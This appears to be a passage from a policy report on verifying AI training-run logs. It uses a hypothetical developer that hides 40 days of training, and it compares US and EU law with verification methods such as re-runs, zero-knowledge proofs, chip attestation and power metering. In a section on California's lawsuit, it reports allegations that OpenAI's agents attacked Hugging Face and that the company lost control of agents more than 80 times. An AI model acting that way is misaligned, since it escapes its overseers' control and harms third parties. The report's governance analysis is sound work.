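### A false entry that nobody contradicts

All these proofs depend on a contradiction, and A's original fraud doesn't contain one. A submits an entry that gives 50 days, the validators check its format and sign it, and every later copy agrees. An IA-CCF audit would complete all five steps and find nothing wrong. Repeating the calculations wouldn't expose the fraud, because they start from A's figures. Even if all seven validators knew the truth when they signed, the log would contain no proof against any of them. Under the definition in *CFT-Forensics*, an auditing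 procedure that named A would be faulty.

Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Other participants can't tell from the station's messages that the report is false. They need more information, such as readings from nearby stations or a satellite image. For A's run, other participants would need evidence about the chips from a source other than A.

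The organisers can still make it harder for A to keep its story consistent. If A files a single entry after the run, it can wait until day 90 and then choose a length that fits under the threshold. The organisers could instead require one entry when training starts and another when it stops, and reject backdated entries. A would then have to plan the lie in advance, declaring the start 40 days late or the end 40 days early. It would also have to keep the undeclared 40 days out of everything it signed for F, its insurers and its investors, since any of those documents could contradict the log.

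Even so, B to G may have done nothing wrong by signing. PeerReview can detect behavior that breaks a protocol's rules, but not behavior that follows the rules and defeats their purpose. In another example, users of a shared storage system choose how much space to contribute, and a user who contributes none breaks no rule. If a training log's rules require only that every field be filled in, a validator that signs A's entry has followed them. A stricter rule could make each signature certify that the validator had seen the cloud company's invoice for the run. A validator that signed without seeing the invoice would then be making a false statement itself.

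If F's invoices or an engineer's testimony later expose the lie, A's signature links A to the false figure. A can be punished only if a contract or a law sets a penalty for that statement.

### A contract among the validators

Shamis and colleagues suggest that the validators sign a binding contract that sets penalties for proven misbehaviour and for failing to produce the ledger. An arbitrator or a court could impose these penalties. The organisers of a training log could extend such a contract to cover false entries.

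Developers could sign such a contract without new legislation, but usually only the parties to a contract can sue under it. In the example log, six of the seven parties are developers or depend on them, which leaves G to bring the case. The contract should therefore give a regulator or another outsider the right to enforce it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model above the 10^26 threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA, they must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models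 internally.

The deployment report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but it does not have to include the model's compute or the length of its training. The law also gives no one a specific power to inspect chips or usage records.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially untrue or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose, or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

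A's entry records only that a run lasted 50 days, so it may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would probably have a stronger case over A's failure to publish a report. The model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model regardless of what A logged, so A had to publish a report when it deployed the model. The attorney general would first have to prove the true number of operations, and could then use the log entry as evidence that A had concealed it.

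The law could apply to the false entry more directly if A's safety framework promised accurate logging. The entry would then violate the framework, and a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a penalty. Developers could add this promise voluntarily, and could later drop it if they published the change and a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project, a watchdog, has already made a similar complaint. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group says OpenAI may have violated the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish.

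The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million and had no exemption for good faith, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is less than half a percent of the $216 million that A's run was worth to F. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too.

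The law's new whistleblower protections are also too narrow to cover everyone who could report a false training log. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the cluster running would know that it ran for 90 days but might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still applies.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act follows SB 53 closely and uses the same 10^26 threshold. The attorney general will be able to sue large developers for missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in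 the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and have the power to make rules, which might be the easiest way to introduce a logging duty.

Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which is a register of training runs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims, and argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One provision of SB 53 could help by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

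### California's attempt to get records from OpenAI

A dispute between California and OpenAI shows how hard it can be for an enforcer to get a developer's records. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. He served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had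 lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

These are allegations, and the court may yet order OpenAI to produce more. But about seven weeks had passed since the September subpoena, while IA-CCF allows a few days for producing a ledger. The dispute is a good reason to send receipts and a copy of the log to the enforcer from the beginning. A log would not have settled this dispute, though, because the attorney general wanted internal records that OpenAI had never put into any shared system.

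California brought the case under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it could plausibly cover a false entry in a public log if the entry was likely to deceive people. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is a large total when a company deceives thousands of customers but a very small one for a single log entry. The court can also order a company to stop a practice and return money, which might matter more to A than the fine.

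### The European Union

The EU AI Act is stricter about training records. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. A's declared and true totals are both above this, so declaring a shorter run would not exempt A from the European rules. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

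Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market must also keep technical documentation for each one, including the computing resources and time used to train it. The Commission can demand this documentation and access to the model, including its source code. Its powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

A developer that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If A's turnover was €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, more than its training run cost. The European penalty is therefore a much more credible deterrent than the Californian one.

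The Commission could ask A for its documentation and compare it with the log. If A gave 50 days in both, it would risk the European fine, because the documentation, unlike the log entry, would be an answer to the Commission. If A told the truth, the Commission would have a document from A that contradicted the log. The duty has a gap for models that stay inside the company, because the rules mainly apply once a developer puts a model on the EU market.

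### Misleading investors

US securities law has no compute threshold. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, and to private companies that sell shares. The company must have known that the statement was false or, in most courts, been reckless about whether it was true. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result, but the SEC doesn't have to show either.

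A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The 48 million chip-hours missing from A's entry cost $96 million at $2 each, which is about half a percent of annual revenue if A earns $20 billion. Under SEC staff guidance on financial statements, even a small misstatement can be material, for example if it affects compliance with regulations. An investor might well care that A had hidden a model from regulators.

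False technical records have led to a securities case before. In 2019 the SEC sued Volkswagen, alleging that it had raised billions of dollars from bond investors while concealing that it had cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars.

A court would be more likely to treat A's entry as a statement to investors if the log was public or if A repeated the 50-day figure in a prospectus. If A gave the false figure only in the log and told investors the truth, A would not have deceived them about the run's length. A listed company must also keep accurate accounts, which would include its payments to F. Its financial auditor might therefore see evidence of the 90 days that most of the log's validators could not.

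### What a duty to log would add

As of December 2026, none of these laws requires a developer to enter its training runs in a shared log. They would reach A's false entry in different ways:

| Law | Compute threshold | Does A have to record the length of the run? | Would the law reach the false entry? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No | If it misleads about catastrophic risk, or if A's framework promises accurate logging | $1 million per violation |
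| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | No | Not before 2027, and then probably on similar terms to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations for systemic risk | Yes, in documentation that the Commission can demand | Only if A gives the Commission the same false figure | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Rule 10b-5 | None | No | If the entry was material to investors and A knew it was false or was reckless | No fixed limit on investors' damages |

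A legislature could close most of these gaps with a fairly short law. It would define when a run starts and ends, list the figures an entry must contain, and require developers to log every run above a threshold. To catch runs like A's, declared as just under 10^26 operations, the logging threshold should be well below the one for other duties. The EU's 10^25 would be a reasonable choice.

The law should also prohibit materially false entries, whether or not they mention catastrophic risk. Developers would have to keep the underlying chip and billing records for several years and hand them over on request. SB 53's five-year retention rule could serve as a model, but it covers only the unredacted versions of published documents.

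A flat penalty would do little to deter companies of this size. A fine for each unrecorded chip-hour would rise with the amount of computing a company hid. At $20 per chip-hour, ten times the assumed rental price, A would owe $960 million for its 48 million missing chip-hours.

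## Whether a logged entry matches what the chips did

A fine for each missing chip-hour is useful only if someone can show how many are missing. An entry is true if what it declares about a set of chips matches what they did. Truth is separate from integrity, because an unaltered entry can still be false, as A's is.

A mismatch can go either way. The chips may have done work that the developer didn't declare, or the developer may have declared work that the chips never did. A may need both kinds, because if anybody asks about the 40 days missing from its entry, it has to say that its 50,000 chips were doing something else. Suppose it declares that they were running inference, which means using a finished model to answer customers' requests. (Chips and hours with no declaration at all are a separate problem.)

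Someone could check A's logged entry by repeating part of the computation, asking A for a mathematical proof, using reports the chips generate about their own activity, or measuring the chips from outside.

### Repeating part of the training

Training is a calculation, so anyone with the same starting weights, data and settings can repeat it and compare the results. Repeating all 50 declared days would take 60 million chip-hours, or $120 million at $2 each, so practical schemes repeat only samples of the run.

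Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described an early scheme of this kind:

1. At random times, the firmware on each chip (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. In Shavit's example this happens once every ten days on average.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the data in order, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. It gives the inspector hashes of the transcript.
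3. The inspector picks chips at random, reads the stored hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one.
4. The developer loads the transcript into a sealed cluster that both sides trust. The cluster re-runs a few segments, each from one set of saved weights to the next, and checks that the results are close enough.

Weights don't change during inference, so honest snapshots from days 51 to 90 would all match a finished model. A's snapshots would instead contain weights from the middle of a training run, and A would have to produce a transcript that led to them.

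The inspector would not need to inspect many chips. Over 40 days, a chip has about a 98% chance of storing at least one snapshot. Suppose A owns 500,000 chips and the inspector doesn't know which 50,000 did the training. A random chip then has almost a 10% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot, and inspecting 23 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one.

A might then admit to the extra training but call it a second run. Both runs would be below 10^26 operations, one with 50 days of training and the other with 40. To prevent this, Shavit proposed that every run start from random weights generated by a public method, so that nobody could present a half-trained model as a new one. But developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model, so the log would need a rule requiring them to name the earlier run in such an entry and add the new operations to its total.

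The scheme relies heavily on the chipmaker, which must approve only firmware that takes the snapshots. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could help a developer by leaving a back door that turns the snapshots off. Many chips already in use also lack the security features the scheme needs. A developer might also construct a false transcript that passes the spot checks, since researchers had already defeated earlier methods of this type. Shavit left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

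### Settling a dispute between A and B

If B re-runs an hour of A's training and gets different weights, either company could be lying. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called refereed delegation to settle such disputes, using a referee that needs only a modest computer.

1. A and B each send the referee hashes of their results at, say, 20 points during the hour. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ.
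2. Both companies repeat the stretch just before that point and send 20 more closely spaced hashes. They continue until the dispute is about a single training step. All this repetition adds less than 6% to the original work.
3. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The companies send hashes for each one, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
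4. The referee checks that operation, recomputing it if necessary, and finds out who was wrong.

This procedure gives the right answer as long as at least one of the companies that did the calculation is honest. This is a much weaker condition than QBFT's, which needs at least five honest validators out of seven. The procedure also protects A if B falsely accuses it. But if B to E all agree to confirm a false result from A, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Arun and colleagues therefore want a wide range of companies that are unlikely to collude or to use the same data centre.

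A single honest outsider with enough chips would therefore suffice. Re-running one hour of A's training takes 50,000 chip-hours and costs about $100,000, which G could pay from a common fund.

But G would have to choose the right hour to re-run. Suppose A cuts 40 days out of its transcript and claims that the weights from day 25 turned into those from day 65 within an hour. Only one of the 1,200 declared hours is then false, and re-running 100 at random would have about an 8% chance of including it. A better method, which Arun and colleagues credit to Jia and colleagues (2021), is to re-run the segments in which the weights changed most. That would probably find the jump at once. If A instead spread the missing time evenly, every declared hour would contain 1.8 hours of real training, and re-running any of them would expose the lie.

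#### Different chips give different answers

Refereed delegation works only if honest companies get exactly the same numbers, because a difference of one bit changes the hash. This is hard because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips divide long sums among their processors in different ways, so they add the numbers in different orders.

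Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters then took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a chip with less memory. RepOps used 32-bit numbers and produced identical results only for jobs on a single chip. Frontier runs use thousands of chips at once and often use smaller number formats, so RepOps was still some way from being able to check A.

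Exact repetition causes less slowdown if the checker uses the same type of chip with the same settings. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. But the repeatable version of one common way of splitting large models across chips loses 64% to 89% of the communication speed. B to E own chips similar to A's, so they are better equipped to repeat A's work than most outsiders.

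### MIRI's design for parties that trust nobody

Shavit's scheme needs chipmakers' firmware and a cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to do without either. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya designed the system for rival states and assumes that each government may be colluding with all of its country's companies. The design would also suit a log whose validators are all developers, which is an easier case.

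The inspector installs taps on the network cables that connect A's servers to the outside. Each tap is a simple device that hashes everything passing through its cable. The inspector receives only the hashes, while A keeps the original data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and A has to supply the matching data to a sealed room in its own data centre, which contains one computer that A trusts and one that the inspector trusts. Each computer repeats the work that supposedly produced the data, and nothing leaves the room unless the two agree. If the sample passes, the inspector learns little else.

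The only parts both sides must trust are simple ones they can take apart, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light and links that carry data in one direction.

This could work well against A's story about inference. The inspector dates the hashes with its own clock, so A can't squeeze 90 days of traffic into 50. If the inspector picks an interval from day 70, A has to supply the customers' requests, the model and the answers. The answers must match the hashes, which invented ones would not, and the inspector's computer must get the same answers when it repeats the work.

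But A could serve real customers on a few thousand chips and train on the rest. The taps do not normally cover the much faster links between chips, because tapping these would be expensive and could slow the work. Cankaya therefore adds other checks, including accounting for the available resources and, optionally, testing what the chips' memory contains.

Cankaya also doubts that checking totals, such as a model's total training compute, is enough to prevent covert AI development. The log's main figure is such a total. Taps would let an inspector ask more detailed questions, such as which model a set of chips was running, even years later with better software.

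The goal is for the hardware to cost less than 10% of what it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install, but nobody has built the whole system. The hardware would also need to be guarded continuously, and the parties would need an agreed procedure for telling cheating from accidents, because a cosmic ray can also corrupt a hash.

### Proofs that anyone can check

A could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that it did a calculation correctly, without revealing the data or the weights. The proof is short, and anybody can check it with public software.

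Such proofs have taken too much computation to be practical for large models. Arun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that making one took at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Proving one training step of a 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes, and a frontier run may have millions of steps. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 times the work of the calculation itself. At that rate, proving A's $216 million run would cost $108 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

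In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that a cheaper approach could slow training by only about 2% to 10%, and that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away. That would be mid-2029. Most of the saving comes from proving samples instead of the whole run:

1. Before training, A publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the training data and the starting weights.
2. At every step, A's chips compute Merkle roots of selected intermediate results and link them in a hash chain. Meanwhile, a device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic between A's servers.
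3. The auditor picks a step at random, and A re-runs it. A then produces a proof that the values match the published roots and that a random sample of the results is correct.
4. Each proof carries a running total of operations. It is valid only if the total is still below a limit that A set at the start.

The sample in step 3 can be small. If 1% of the results are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

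A's run adds about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. If A had promised to stay below 10^26, the running total would pass the limit on day 58, and A couldn't produce a valid proof for any later step. If A stopped making proofs on day 50 and kept training, the proven record would end with the hash of the weights from day 50, which would not match the model A later released.

The validators' software could check such a proof automatically before accepting an entry. Five colluding validators could still approve an entry without a valid proof, but any reader who ran the check would notice. The validators' honesty therefore matters much less than usual.

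Without the auditor's device, however, A could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never happened. A cheaper version of the design uses network cards that sign their own records, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it weaker, because someone could tamper with the cards or their supply chain.

The 36-month estimate seems optimistic. It depends on solving 13 open problems, and the design covers only the first, largest stage of training for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights at a time. The riskiest problem is proving that backpropagation, the half of a training step that calculates how to change the weights, was done correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this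 for a model with a million parameters or more. They presumably mean proofs that use the chips' own arithmetic, since they also describe proofs for larger models that used simpler arithmetic instead. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

### Chips that report on themselves

AI chips already measure some of their own activity. If each chip signed its measurements with a private key that its owner could not extract, the signed figures from A's 50,000 chips would total 108 million chip-hours, and nobody would have to rely on A's own claim. A signed statement by hardware about what it is running is called an attestation.

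Some current chips can attest that they have loaded the expected software and model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this typically isn't practical yet for large-scale training and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious weakness here, because A owns the chips and can take as long as it needs to dismantle them. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against tampering among the open challenges.

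*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks all data and instructions going in and out. The processors in a cluster could combine their figures and sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10^26 operations" without giving the exact number. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. A could get such a statement for a 50-day run but not a 90-day one.

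Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that early versions might have to compromise on security. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour a different approach, estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

#### Who controls the keys

A reader accepts a chip's signature because somebody has certified that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. If A could certify keys, it could make software that imitated a chip and signed whatever A wanted. The chipmaker usually certifies the keys, but it is not very independent. Nvidia depends on developers for much of its income, and Google designs its own AI chips and trains frontier models on them, so it would be vouching for itself.

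Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, and the supply chain monitored closely enough to satisfy everyone involved. They leave open who should set the rules the processors enforce, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. For a training log, a regulator could certify the keys after taking apart a random sample of the devices.

Cankaya is sceptical that rivals will ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple circuits. Companies in one country under one regulator may not need guarantees that strong, but A would still have ample opportunity to tamper.

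Without a sealed device, an operator can more easily disguise training from the chips' own readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a 2026 paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, cites a test in which such readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compares the chips' power readings with measurements at the wall socket. The two agreed closely for ordinary work, but some disguises raised the power drawn by the rest of the computer from between 68 and 80 watts to between 180 and 230. A meter at the wall could therefore detect disguises that the chips' readings missed.

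### Measuring the current from outside

An inspector who owns the meter doesn't have to trust A's chips or software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested how much an inspector can learn about a single chip from such a meter. Kimpson used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a power cable and measures changes in the current.

Kimpson recorded the chip's current for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running inference. A statistical model learned the patterns of current during the permitted activities, inference and idling. It then flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Kimpson also tried five ways of disguising the training.

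The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of prohibited training, including the disguised ones. In a second test, the operator hid training by alternating it with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If A had declared inference for days 51 to 90, a monitor this good would raise the alarm almost immediately. But one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours adds up to about 136,000 a day across 50,000 chips. The inspector could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips set them off together, as they would in a large training run. An alarm also means only that the current doesn't look like the declared work, so new inference software might cause one.

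The bigger weakness is the reference recording, because A controls the chips while the inspector makes it. If A leaves something out, the problem is obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. But if A secretly trains during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal. It can then miss the hidden training without raising any alarms on permitted work, so the inspector has no sign that the recording was bad. G should therefore supervise the recording, supply the inference requests itself and re-run some of the answers.

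#### One meter for a whole data centre

Fitting 50,000 coils would be a lot of work, but a meter on the building's power supply might be enough. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

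The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically. This hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with the disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. If that held for A, its hidden training would take 77 to 147 days instead of 40.

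These results come from simulated data centres, and other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. But A would have to hide for 40 days, and an inspector who was suspicious after one day could examine the next day more closely.

#### What a power meter can't count

A could also have reached its false total by recording all 90 days but reporting utilisation as 22% instead of 40%. Detecting training would not expose this lie, because A admits that it was training. The inspector would have to count the operations the chips performed, and power draw is a poor guide to that count.

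Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple sum:

energy = declared operations × their energy cost + hidden operations × their energy cost + overhead

On an A100, an operation with 16-bit numbers used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. An inspector has to accept the higher figure as consistent with an honest log. If A's declared work uses the lower one, A has 1.09 picojoules to spare for each declared operation. A hidden operation with 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so A could fit in about two of them for each declared operation without exceeding the expected energy, provided that the chips had time to do them.

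With time and overhead taken into account, the meter could miss hidden work equal to at most 116% of what the chips could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

To pass off 40% utilisation as 22%, A has to hide only 18%, which a meter alone could easily miss. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that re-running the declared work under known conditions, together with other restrictions on the operator, could lower the detection limit to 5.9%, which is low enough to detect A's 18%. They measured A100s in a laboratory, so the limits for A's newer chips may differ.

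A power meter also can't confirm that A did the declared work. It can show that A used more energy than its declaration explains, but A might have used the expected amount on something else.

### Which checks rivals could run

B to E could run some of these checks themselves, but they would need an outsider's help to make most of them trustworthy.

| Check | Could B to E run it? | What needs an outsider | What the checker learns about A |
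|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Yes, with A's data and weights | Choosing the samples and supervising the sealed cluster | Whether the samples pass, or A's data, settings and weights if the work takes place outside a sealed cluster |
| Network taps | Only if A lets them install equipment | Owning the taps and one of the computers in the sealed room | When traffic passed, and whether the samples match |
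| Cryptographic proof | Yes, from anywhere | Owning the device that records A's network traffic | The limit on compute, the number of layers and the model's approximate size |
| Signed chip reports | Yes, from anywhere | Certifying the keys and inspecting chips for tampering | Total compute, or only whether it is below a limit |
| Current or power | Only if A lets them install meters | Owning the meters and supervising the reference recording | When the chips were training and how much power they used |

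B to E have the right chips and staff to re-run A's training, but A would be very unlikely to give them its data and weights. A sealed cluster solves that problem if someone other than a competitor supervises it. The supervisor should also choose the samples, because friendly rivals could agree to re-run only the ones that were logged honestly.

Proofs and signed reports would suit rivals much better. B or a journalist could check them without visiting A or learning how it trains models. Even if all seven validators were developers and colluded, a false proof would still fail. But neither method is ready for a run of A's size, and both depend on equipment or keys that A must not control.

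Coarse physical measurements reveal less than A might fear. FAR.AI's account of its workshop lists this as an advantage where companies or countries worry about leaks. Detailed measurements are riskier, because researchers have worked out the design of AI models from a chip's magnetic field. G could keep the recordings inside A's data centre and report only the alarms.

For A's 50-day entry, G could start by metering the building's power. If the meter showed a pattern typical of training on day 70, when A had declared inference, G could ask A to reproduce a sample of that day's answers on the same number of chips. If A had been training, it could reproduce the answers it gave its few real customers, but it would not have records of enough requests to keep 50,000 chips busy. G could establish this without learning anything about how A trained the model, and without a vote from B to E.

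## Training runs that never reach the log

A log is complete if every relevant chip-hour has an entry. A developer could leave it incomplete by training a model on chips that nobody else knows about and submitting no entry. Metering would not reveal the run, because whoever does the metering can only meter buildings they know about.

The organisers have to decide which chip-hours are relevant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Checking smaller jobs would take more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

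The claim that a log is complete has two parts: the developer has made no large undeclared use of the clusters the checker knows about, and it has no other large clusters. Developer A's missing 40 days contradict the first part, and a secret data centre would contradict the second. A developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever is easier to hide, so careful accounts of A's known chips are of little use if A can buy others in secret.

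### No submission, no vote

In QBFT, a vote begins when a proposer sends out a block. If A submits nothing about its run, B to G have nothing to accept or reject. Even if all seven validators were honest, the log would be the same whether A had trained a model in secret or switched off its chips. Raising the quorum, adding outsiders or changing the consensus method would not change this, because these affect only how validators handle the messages they receive.

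The log's rules can at least make it harder for a developer to hide a run by staying silent. Suppose every developer must file a return each fortnight that covers all its chips, even if it trained nothing. The validators' software can check that each return has arrived. A developer would then have to sign a false statement to hide a run, and might face the penalties for false statements. But the software can't tell whether a return leaves out a data centre.

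Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom also relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None of the three governments had an independent technical way to check that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting starts from the chips instead of the entries. A chip can be in use for at most 24 hours a day, so someone who knows how many chips a developer has can work out how much of their time is unexplained. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chips because electricity has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to track. The procedure has six steps:

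1. Count the developer's chips of each type, and find out when it had them.
2. Multiply chips by hours to get the capacity in chip-hours.
3. Add up every declared use, including training, inference, experiments, repairs and idle time.
4. Check that a sample of the declared uses really happened, for example by re-running them.
5. Subtract the declared chip-hours from the capacity.
6. Compare the remainder with the smallest amount that would matter.

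*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose an outsider knows that A had 50,000 chips for all 90 days, and A has declared only the training run:

| | Calculation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 50,000 × 24 × 90 | 108 million |
| Declared | 50,000 × 24 × 50 | 60 million |
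| Unexplained | 108 million − 60 million | 48 million |

Comparing a developer's logged chip-hours with its total chip-hours can reveal unlogged training runs only if the developer declares everything its chips do. If the log covered only training runs, an honest developer that used half its chip-hours to serve customers would also have a large gap.

The organisers also need to decide how large a gap they can tolerate. A's gap of 48 million chip-hours is too small for a new run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, which would take about 69 million, but large enough at 60%, which would take 46 million. A could also cross the threshold by extending its declared run, which already stands at 8.6 × 10^25 operations and would pass 10^26 with about 9.4 million more chip-hours at 40% utilisation. To rule that out, the unexplained chip-hours would have to be below 9% of A's capacity.

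A could also hide 6 million chip-hours on its known cluster and another 6 million on a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each place at half the overall limit, which here would be 4.7 million.

These sums can balance even when the inputs are false. If A supplies the chip count, it can claim that F took the 50,000 chips back after day 50. The capacity is then 60 million chip-hours, which matches the declared use, so no chip-hours appear to be missing. Someone other than A has to supply both the number of chips and the dates.

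### Where an independent chip count could come from

| Source | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records or a chip registry | How many chips A bought | Chipmakers and resellers | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the records began |
| Cloud billing records | How many chips A rented, and for how long | Every cloud company A uses | Chips that A owns |
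| Site inspections | How many chips are in a building | A, unless the law gives inspectors a right of entry | Buildings nobody has told the inspectors about |
| Electricity records | Roughly how many chips are running | The power company, or A if it generates its own power | What the chips are doing |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Nobody | Hidden sites and the number of chips inside a building |
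| Reports from staff | Undeclared chips or runs | Individual employees | Projects with a few loyal staff |

Sales records are probably the best place to start looking for unlogged runs. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain and many small sites can now train one model together. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each could do A's run, and none would stand out from above. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) also lists the small number of companies with enough computing power as a reason checks on compute are workable.

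A registry would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors would check random samples. Suppose A moved 5,000 of its 50,000 registered chips to a secret site. An inspector who asked to see 44 random chips would have a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. But these checks wouldn't detect chips that were never registered. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips are a challenge, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

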